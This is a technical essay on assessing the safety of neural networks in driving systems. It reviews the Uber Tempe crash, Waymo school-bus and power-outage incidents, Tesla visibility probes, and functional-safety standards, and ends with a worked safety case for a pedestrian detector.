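On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to supervise it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

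The system combined a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 miles an hour (71 km/h). The software then had to classify her as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other" and predict where she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
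| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Uber's software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. This need not have been fatal, because a car should avoid a bicycle too, but the wrong classes also distorted the software's predictions of her movement. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of its class. A vehicle's goal was to continue along its lane, while an "other" object had no goal and counted as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new.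 It therefore treated a woman walking across the road as a series of new objects, each either stationary or about to move along the next lane. Her earlier positions would have shown that she was moving sideways, whatever her class. Kurd and Kelly's criteria exclude such fluctuating outputs, which the rest of Uber's software made much more dangerous.

Classifying her correctly might not have saved her either, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a marked crossing. It could predict such a crossing only from the movement of someone it had continuously classified as a pedestrian.

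The software placed her in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and a programmed delay then kept it from braking hard. Uber had set a one-second delay for any emergency that called for braking at more than 7 metres per second squared, or for a very sudden increase in braking. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but the software gave the operator no warning. Uber said it had added the delay because false alarms might cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour.

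A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows how much each of these choices mattered. At 2.5 seconds before the impact, the car was about 48 metres away and could have stopped in about 42, even within Uber's limits on braking. A correct prediction at that point would have prevented the crash. At 1.2 seconds, about 22 metres remained and the car was moving at 19.3 metres per second. Steady braking at 7 metres per second squared would have reduced its speed at impact to

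√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second,

or about 18 miles an hour, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force.

Only the changing classifications can be attributed to a learned component, and that is an inference, because the NTSB does not describe the classifier's internal design or training data. Engineers chose to discard the earlier positions, not to account for people crossing outside crosswalks, and to delay braking. They also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

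The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television programme on her phone. She had looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds before the crash. NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also blamed Uber's weak safety culture. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one in late 2017 and rarely checked the videos of its operators at work. NTSB called the operator's inattention a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. HSE's assumption that an operator fails about one time in ten seems too low for someone who had supervised the same route 73 times.

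People cross roads away from marked crossings every day, so this condition was within the operational design domain, but the system did not represent it adequately. Uber's rules allowed tests at night, and its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing this way, and Uber used moving dummies to train them for it.

Uber's earlier record gave little warning. Since September 2016, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of these, and no test car hit a person.

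After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and braked at once, even when braking could only soften a collision. Uber also left Volvo's system switched on, restored the second operator and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away. In Uber's own simulation, the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. As with NASA's improved flight controller, this result is weak evidence about failures that the engineers had not already studied.

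### Waymo and school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at such a bus and then drove around it, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and judged in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that there had probably been similar incidents before, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

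Waymo explained the cause in December, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing "priority vehicles", including school buses. A software release that reached much of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The new predictions sometimes led the software to calculate that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, so the car drove on. The recall covered 3,067 cars. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It corrected the software on every car between 5 and 17 November.

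The cars had recognised the school buses well enough to stop or slow down, so the buses were not novel to them. The fault appeared when a new prediction method passed its results to an older rule, and testing either part alone could easily have missed it. The ACAS Xu collisions were similar, in that parts that worked on their own failed in combination. Waymo does not say whether the new predictor was a neural network. No fallback prevented these violations, because the software had calculated that driving on was right. Waymo says the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing the buses.

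Waymo considered its corrections sufficient and, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reports that the empty car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Advocates of monitors recommend that a car stop and consult a person when unsure, but here that fallback failed because the person answered incorrectly. Nobody has published an explanation for the wrong answer.

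In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the inquiry covers 2,895 cars, and NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet said what caused the later incidents, and they may have more than one cause. The error in Austin, for example, came from a person, not from the rule about obstructing buses.

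### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

A power cut on 20 December 2025 disabled traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a junction with dark signals as an all-way stop, as human drivers are usually required to do. Many nevertheless stopped in the street, and *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of them stationary with their hazard lights flashing.

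In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explains that a car at a dark traffic signal occasionally asks a remote assistant to confirm its choice. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but requests rose so sharply that a backlog formed and some cars had to wait for an answer. The cars could handle a single dark signal, but thousands on the same day created a new condition that no test of one car at one junction would reveal.

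An example with invented figures shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose that 20 assistants each take half a minute to answer a request, so together they can handle 40 a minute. On a normal day, 10 requests arrive each minute and nobody waits long. If a power cut raises this to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last will wait another 15 minutes. A fallback that is reliable for one car can therefore fail when many cars need it at once.

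The halted cars also blocked one another. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately. Hundreds of stopped cars can block a city, even though stopping is often the safest action for a single car that cannot interpret its surroundings. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns of the same problem in an earthquake, flood or fire, and notes that mobile phone networks also failed that weekend. It is not clear how much lost connections contributed, because the only detailed explanation comes from Waymo and no regulator appears to have published a finding.

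Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, reports that Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. The company also promised an update that gives every car information about regional power cuts. This should make dark signals less confusing during the next power cut, but a different citywide event could still overload the assistants.

### Tesla in poor visibility

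Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras, and the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. According to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.4 million cars in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026, it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* cites a Reuters report that nine crashes, one of them fatal, preceded this step.

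NHTSA is examining Tesla's "degradation detection", a monitor of the kind that Kurd and Kelly's fault-tolerance criterion requires. It should recognise when glare, dust or something else in the air has reduced what the cameras can see, and warn the driver. Drivers meet glare and dust on ordinary roads, so these conditions are unfamiliar only if the training data or the designers' tests barely covered them. It is not public how well they were covered, or whether the monitor missed the poor visibility in these crashes, warned too late, or gave warnings that the drivers ignored.

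Even a timely warning helps only if the driver is attentive. Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái*, a Vietnamese news report, describes an NBC News investigation that found dozens of videos of drivers apparently asleep in moving Teslas. Some owners had covered the cabin camera with a folded banknote to defeat the system that checks their attention. Soha describes the engineering analysis as the last stage before NHTSA decides on a recall. As far as recent reports show, NHTSA has not announced a finding or required a remedy.

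In October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in California at night and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving engaged. Digital Trends notes that investigators had not confirmed this, and that nobody had shown that poor visibility played a part, although flares and flashing lights surrounded the scene. It would therefore be premature to guess the cause.

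### What investigations can show

Investigations reveal causes of failure that test scores and crash rates do not show. Testing the classifier on separate images would not have uncovered Uber's rule for discarding an object's earlier positions, because the rule did harm only when the object's class changed from moment to moment. The school-bus fault caused no collisions, so a complete count of Waymo's crashes would not have revealed it. Findings about one system can also be useful to other manufacturers. An assessor who has read the Tempe report can ask any developer what happens to an object's history when its class changes.

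Case reports cannot show how often a system fails in unfamiliar conditions, because investigators start from the failures. Neither Waymo's recall filing nor NHTSA's opening document gives the total number of stopped school buses the cars met. The 12 citations would mean a failure rate of 1.2 per cent if the cars met 1,000 buses, but 0.012 per cent if they met 100,000. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the regulator's later filing, reports that NHTSA has kept even the total number of incidents confidential. The power cut is a partial exception, because Waymo published the number of dark signals its cars crossed, though not the number of cars that got stuck.

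Reasoning backwards from a crash can also make its causes look more decisive than they were. Uber's software may have switched between classes on many of those 50,000 trips without harming anyone. To learn how dangerous the switching was, investigators would need to count the uneventful trips on which it happened, and companies rarely publish such data. Investigators also miss the novel situations that networks handle well, because nobody opens an inquiry when a Waymo car correctly avoids a sofa lying on the road. Case reports therefore understate how well networks handle novelty, while demonstrations selected by developers overstate it.

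### Human errors and shared faults

Human drivers also fail in unusual conditions. After the Tempe investigation, the NTSB told the US Senate that 36,560 people had died on American roads in 2018, and that the large majority of these crashes could be directly linked to human error. In Austin that January morning, five other vehicles passed the school bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. Waymo's safety board considered how often people illegally pass school buses before deciding on the recall. It is fair to compare these systems with human drivers, and an assessor who demanded perfection in every unusual scene could keep a system off the road even though it was safer than they are.

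But the comparison usually concerns average rates, and machines with the same software can fail together. Suppose that each car in a fleet of 3,000 has a 1-in-1,000 chance of blocking a street on any given day. If the cars fail independently, about three block a street each day, and more than ten do so only about once in nine years. If a single shared cause accounts for every failure, all 3,000 cars fail on an average of one day in 1,000, and none fail on the other days. The average is three a day in both cases, but a fire service would have far more trouble with the second. Human drivers can also fail from a shared cause, such as black ice, but a single software release can give every car in a fleet the same new fault.

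A company can also correct a fault across its whole fleet quickly. Waymo corrected the software on 3,067 cars in 12 days, faster than any campaign could improve human driving. If engineers do not yet have a correction, they can narrow the operational design domain instead. In May 2026, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) disclosed that on faster roads its cars might detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. NHTSA reports that Waymo had already tightened its weather limits and updated the maps for all affected cars while it worked on a permanent remedy. NHTSA also reports that Waymo restricted motorway driving in another recall that year, after cars entered closed construction zones on motorways. Narrowing the domain protects people immediately, but only from conditions the company has already identified.

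A fast correction is not enough if it is incomplete, as NHTSA suspects the school-bus correction was. Releasing new software to a few cars first limits the harm from a bad release, but a short trial may not reveal a rare fault. At two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet drove about 18 million miles between mid-September and mid-November 2025, or 1.5 million for each of the 12 citations. At that rate, a 500,000-mile trial would have had about a 70 per cent chance of producing no citation. Violations that no police officer or bus camera recorded were presumably more common, but Waymo's engineers would have had to look for them.

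## What standards and assessors accept as evidence

An assessor has to decide before a system enters service whether the evidence for its safety is good enough. Standards set out what developers should do and show at each integrity level. Most of the standards in force describe conventional software. Committees have been drafting versions for machine learning for several years, but by late 2026 they had finished only some.

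### IEC 61508 and the safety bag

Kurd, Kelly and Austin wrote in 2007 that IEC 61508 allowed neural networks in safety-critical systems only at integrity level 1, the lowest. The standard itself is vaguer and slightly less strict. A table in Part 3 of the 2010 edition grades software design techniques for each level. It has no recommendation for or against "artificial intelligence – fault correction" at level 1 and grades it "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4. Developers may still use a technique graded this way if they justify the choice and agree it with the assessor. The entry covers AI that helps a system predict and correct faults, and the table has no entry for networks that find people in images.

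According to the 2007 paper, a network may also serve as a safety bag. In the first edition of the standard, a safety bag is a monitor on a separate computer, built to a different specification from the main one. It has to ensure that the main computer's actions are safe, but not that they are correct. This role better suits the opposite arrangement, in which simple conventional software monitors the network. For example, if a network sets the flow of coolant through a reactor, the safety bag only has to keep the valve from closing too far, which doesn't require calculating the best flow.

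The techniques that IEC 61508 recommends are of limited use for a neural network. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, notes that AI is built by very different methods from those in conventional safety standards. Developers therefore cannot rely on having followed established good practice, and need another argument for safety.

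British nuclear regulators ask for evidence that the makers of a computer-based system worked to a high standard, and for an independent assessment of the finished system. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study by the consultancy Adelard for the Office for Nuclear Regulation, explains why neural networks weaken both kinds of evidence. Good development practice works because each stage exposes mistakes from the stage before. For example, a reviewer can compare code with a design, but nobody can do the same with a network's weights. Independent assessors can do little with the trained network except test it.

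### What newer standards ask for

The international bodies ISO and IEC have published general advice on AI in safety functions, but no requirements yet. Their report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), describes risks and methods for using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions to guard AI-controlled equipment, and using AI to design safety functions. A planned specification, TS 22440, will set requirements for the same uses, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project listing from the German standards body DIN. Developers will have to apply it together with the existing safety standards. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

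ISO (2024) issued ISO/PAS 8800 for the car industry as a "publicly available specification", a provisional kind of standard. It explains how to apply ISO 26262 to AI systems. Developers who follow it must set requirements for their datasets, test the trained model, monitor it after release, and connect this evidence in a safety argument. They must also choose and justify the acceptable error rates themselves.

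Aviation sets clearer limits on what a network may do. Its standards grade functions from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. A failure at level C may greatly increase the crew's workload and perhaps cause some injuries. A joint American and European committee is writing a standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft, the first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples before entering service, and only where the hazard analysis gives level C or below. The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which came out that month, still lists the standard as under development.

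EASA has set the same limit for the first applications it will accept, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. It asks for generalisation bounds, tests on independent data that reflect operating conditions, evidence that the network tolerates noise and adverse situations, and checks that the data are complete and correctly labelled. These objectives come from EASA's concept papers, which it applies case by case. In 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. It planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

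The American Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts more weight on the finished network. It asks applicants to set requirements for properties such as the expected error, how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. It objects that the draft standard concentrates on how developers work rather than on what they produce, much as Kurd, Kelly and Austin objected to earlier proposals for certifying networks. The FAA also defines any output for an input outside the operational design domain as unintended behaviour. This would presumably include a detector's correct reading of a foreign traffic sign outside that domain.

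The FAA has agreed on a way to certify one network, which Collins Aerospace built to recommend a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is only at level D. The network replaces an algorithm that needed much more computing. As with ACAS Xu, the developers presumably had correct answers to compare its outputs with. The case is a useful precedent for replacing a known calculation, but a much weaker one for recognising pedestrians.

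### Verifying a network without a full specification

If nobody can fully specify a task, it is unclear what an assessor can verify the network against. Adelard points out that if engineers had a conventional way to determine the right output for every input, they could probably use it instead of AI.

To test a detector, people only need to judge whether it is right about particular images, and they usually can. The requirement "miss no more than 1 person in 200 within 40 metres" is precise except for the word "person", which people define by labelling images one at a time. The assessor therefore verifies the network against a stated error rate on labelled examples under stated conditions. Unlike a written definition, which would apply to every possible image, the labels cover only images that somebody has collected.

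The training and test labels can also share a mistake. Suppose the labelling instructions ask for "pedestrians" and the labellers leave out people pushing bicycles. The network learns to ignore such people, and the test scores its failure to detect them as correct. More test images marked by the same labellers would not reveal the fault. Finding it requires comparing the labels with what the system's designers meant.

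AMLAS, which Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, is a method for building a safety case from this kind of evidence. The committee writing the aviation standard drew on it. AMLAS has six stages, each of which produces part of the argument in the same Goal Structuring Notation that Kurd and Kelly used:

1. Developers define the network's role in the system and take its safety requirements from the analysis of the system's hazards.
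2. They turn these into requirements that they can measure, covering both ordinary performance and robustness to changing conditions.
3. They set requirements for the data, collect them, and check that the data meet the requirements.
4. They train the network and justify their choice of design and training method.
5. Verifiers test the network on data that the developers did not use, and may add formal proofs.
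6. Developers install the network in the system, test the two together, and plan how to detect errors and broken assumptions in service.

Under AMLAS, data should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the pedestrian detector, relevant images come from a camera like the car's, mounted at the same height. A complete set covers the conditions in the operational design domain, and an accurate one has correct labels. A balanced set has enough examples of each important kind of pedestrian, even if that means including more wheelchair users than a random sample of the street would.

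The data requirements and the operational design domain thus largely serve as a specification. The main objection is that nobody can show that either is complete. Suppose that developers describe road scenes by ten conditions, such as light, rain and a pedestrian's posture, and each has five possible values. This gives 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, combinations. It is much easier to include every pair of values somewhere in the data, because there are only 1,125 pairs and each scene contains 45 of them. Fewer than a hundred well-chosen scenes could cover them all. But those scenes could still omit the person on crutches in heavy rain at dusk, which is one of 15,000 possible combinations of three values.

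This kind of coverage is complete only for the conditions on the list. If nobody thought to list people carrying large objects, the data could pass every check without including a man with a mattress on his head. EASA considered this problem difficult enough to make data completeness and representativeness one of the three tasks of its MLEAP project.

An assessor can estimate how often a system will meet kinds of input missing from a sample, without knowing what those kinds are. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, uses the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample. If a random sample of a million pedestrians contains 200 such kinds, the chance that the next pedestrian belongs to an unseen kind is about 200 in a million, or 0.02 per cent. A car that encounters 200 pedestrians an hour would then meet an unseen kind about once in 25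 hours. Its detector may still recognise most of these people, but the assessor now has an estimate of how often safety depends on recognising a kind absent from the sample. The method assumes that the sample comes from the streets where the car will drive, and somebody has to decide what counts as a different kind.

The objection about completeness is correct, but it also applies to conventional software. Uber's engineers wrote explicit goals for pedestrians and left out crossing the road away from a marked crossing. However, a reviewer can read a written specification and notice such an omission, and a programmer can usually correct it without affecting the rest of the software. Adelard notes that retraining a network to correct one error can introduce others anywhere.

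### A simple component that limits the network

Adelard describes three claims that developers can make in a safety case without showing that the network is always right: that the system can tolerate the network's errors, that other components stop those errors from causing harm, or that the network prevents greater risks than it creates. To support either of the first two claims, engineers often place a simple component between the network and the machinery.

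This works well when the output is a quantity with a known safe range, as with the coolant valve. If engineers fit a mechanical stop to the valve, the safety argument depends on the stop, which they can inspect and test by ordinary methods, and the network needs no integrity level of its own.

A limit of this kind does not justify using the network. Adelard observes that even a random number generator would be safe behind it. British regulation requires makers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so they must also show that the network does better than a conventional component. Narrow limits are easier to defend but leave the network less room to be useful.

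The arrangement also works for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. A network might propose a route for a robot through a cluttered building, and a conventional program could check it against a map before the robot moves. Even if most of the proposed routes were bad, they would pose no danger as long as the checker rejected them and the map was correct.

Checking the network's inputs is harder. A car can use its position to stay out of areas where its makers have not tested it, but detecting unfamiliar images requires another model that depends on training data. Adelard advises against relying heavily on such monitors, which have had mixed test results, and warns against treating a network's confidence score as a probability in reliability calculations. Changing the surroundings sometimes makes more sense. Engineers could install lamps and light meters inside a nuclear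 site to keep the lighting within the range they tested, though this is not possible for every public road.

A component that checked the pedestrian detector's output would have to find people itself. Engineers can avoid part of this difficulty by checking only whether something solid is in the car's path, which lidar can detect. A rule that brakes for any such object does not need to distinguish a person from a pushchair.

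But the rule acts too late for someone about to step into the road. At 50 km/h, with braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car takes about two seconds to stop. A child running at 3 metres per second covers 6 metres in that time. To be safe whatever the child does, the checker would have to brake for anybody within 6 metres of the car's path, and the car could hardly drive along a street with pavements. At 20 km/h the distance shrinks to 2.4 metres, so a lower speed limit near people would help. Any more permissive rule requires predicting who will step out, which takes much of the perception that the checker was meant to avoid.

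### A safety argument for the pedestrian detector

Suppose the detector controls emergency braking in a car with a human driver, in town streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in rain but not snow. The two main hazards are failing to detect a person and braking dangerously when there is no need. For each hazard, the assessor requires fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, the upper limit for level 2.

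The following figures are invented. The car passes 200 pedestrians an hour, and one in a million steps out in a way that only the emergency brake can prevent a collision. This happens once in 5,000 hours, so the detector may miss (fail to report in time) at most 1 in 200 of these people. By the 3/N rule, 600 independent encounters without a miss would support that limit with 95 per cent confidence.

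Collecting 600 encounters for testing from ordinary driving would take three million hours, so developers would have to stage most of them with actors and dummies, and then argue that the staged encounters resemble real emergencies. Evidence about false braking is easier to collect, because the detector can run in ordinary cars without controlling the brakes while engineers record when it would have braked. A thousand cars running non-stop would cover three million hours in about four months.

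The limit of 1 in 200 is also too weak by itself. If wheelchair users are 1 in 500 pedestrians, a detector that missed all of them but no one else would meet the limit, and would have a 30 per cent chance of completing 600 randomly chosen encounters without a miss. The developers therefore need a separate requirement for each important group. With 30 groups and 600 encounters for each, they would need 18,000 encounters.

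| Claim | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| The car brakes safely if the detector reports a person in time | Calculations, proofs about the braking rule, track tests | People may move in ways that the rule does not predict |
| Missing at most 1 in 200 people in each group is safe enough | Hazard analysis, traffic records | Emergencies may be more common than the records suggest, and the list of groups may be incomplete |
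| The data cover the operational design domain | Coverage of listed conditions, independent checks of labels, Good–Turing estimate | Nobody may have listed some conditions |
| The detector meets the limit for each group | 600 staged encounters per group without a miss | Actors and dummies may be easier to recognise than people in real emergencies |
| Small changes to an image do not make the detector miss a person | Tests with blur and rain, proofs of local robustness | Proofs cover only the surroundings of chosen images |
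| The system responds safely to conditions outside the domain | Tests with snow and a dirty lens, comparison with lidar | The monitor may miss less obvious changes, and there may be no safe response |
| Dangerous false braking is rare enough | Three million hours of recorded driving without control of the brakes | Engineers must judge which false alarms would have been dangerous |
| The evidence remains valid in service | Incident records, new tests after each software change | The car may not register a person it missed |

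The argument holds only if all eight claims are true. If an assessor were 95 per cent sure of each, and doubts about one claim were unrelated to doubts about the others, the chance that all eight were true would be only 66 per cent. Strong evidence for the braking calculation cannot make up for weak evidence about the data. The staged encounters and the coverage of the data are the weakest parts of the argument, because both depend on how well people have anticipated what will happen on the road.

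How much these gaps matter depends on what would happen without the detector. If a driver is watching the road and the detector misses someone, the outcome is no worse than in a car without emergency braking, provided the driver has not become less careful because of the system. An assessor could then accept the system mainly on the evidence about false braking and treat correct detections as a benefit. In a driverless car, no driver can compensate for a missed detection, so the same detector needs convincing evidence for every row of the table.
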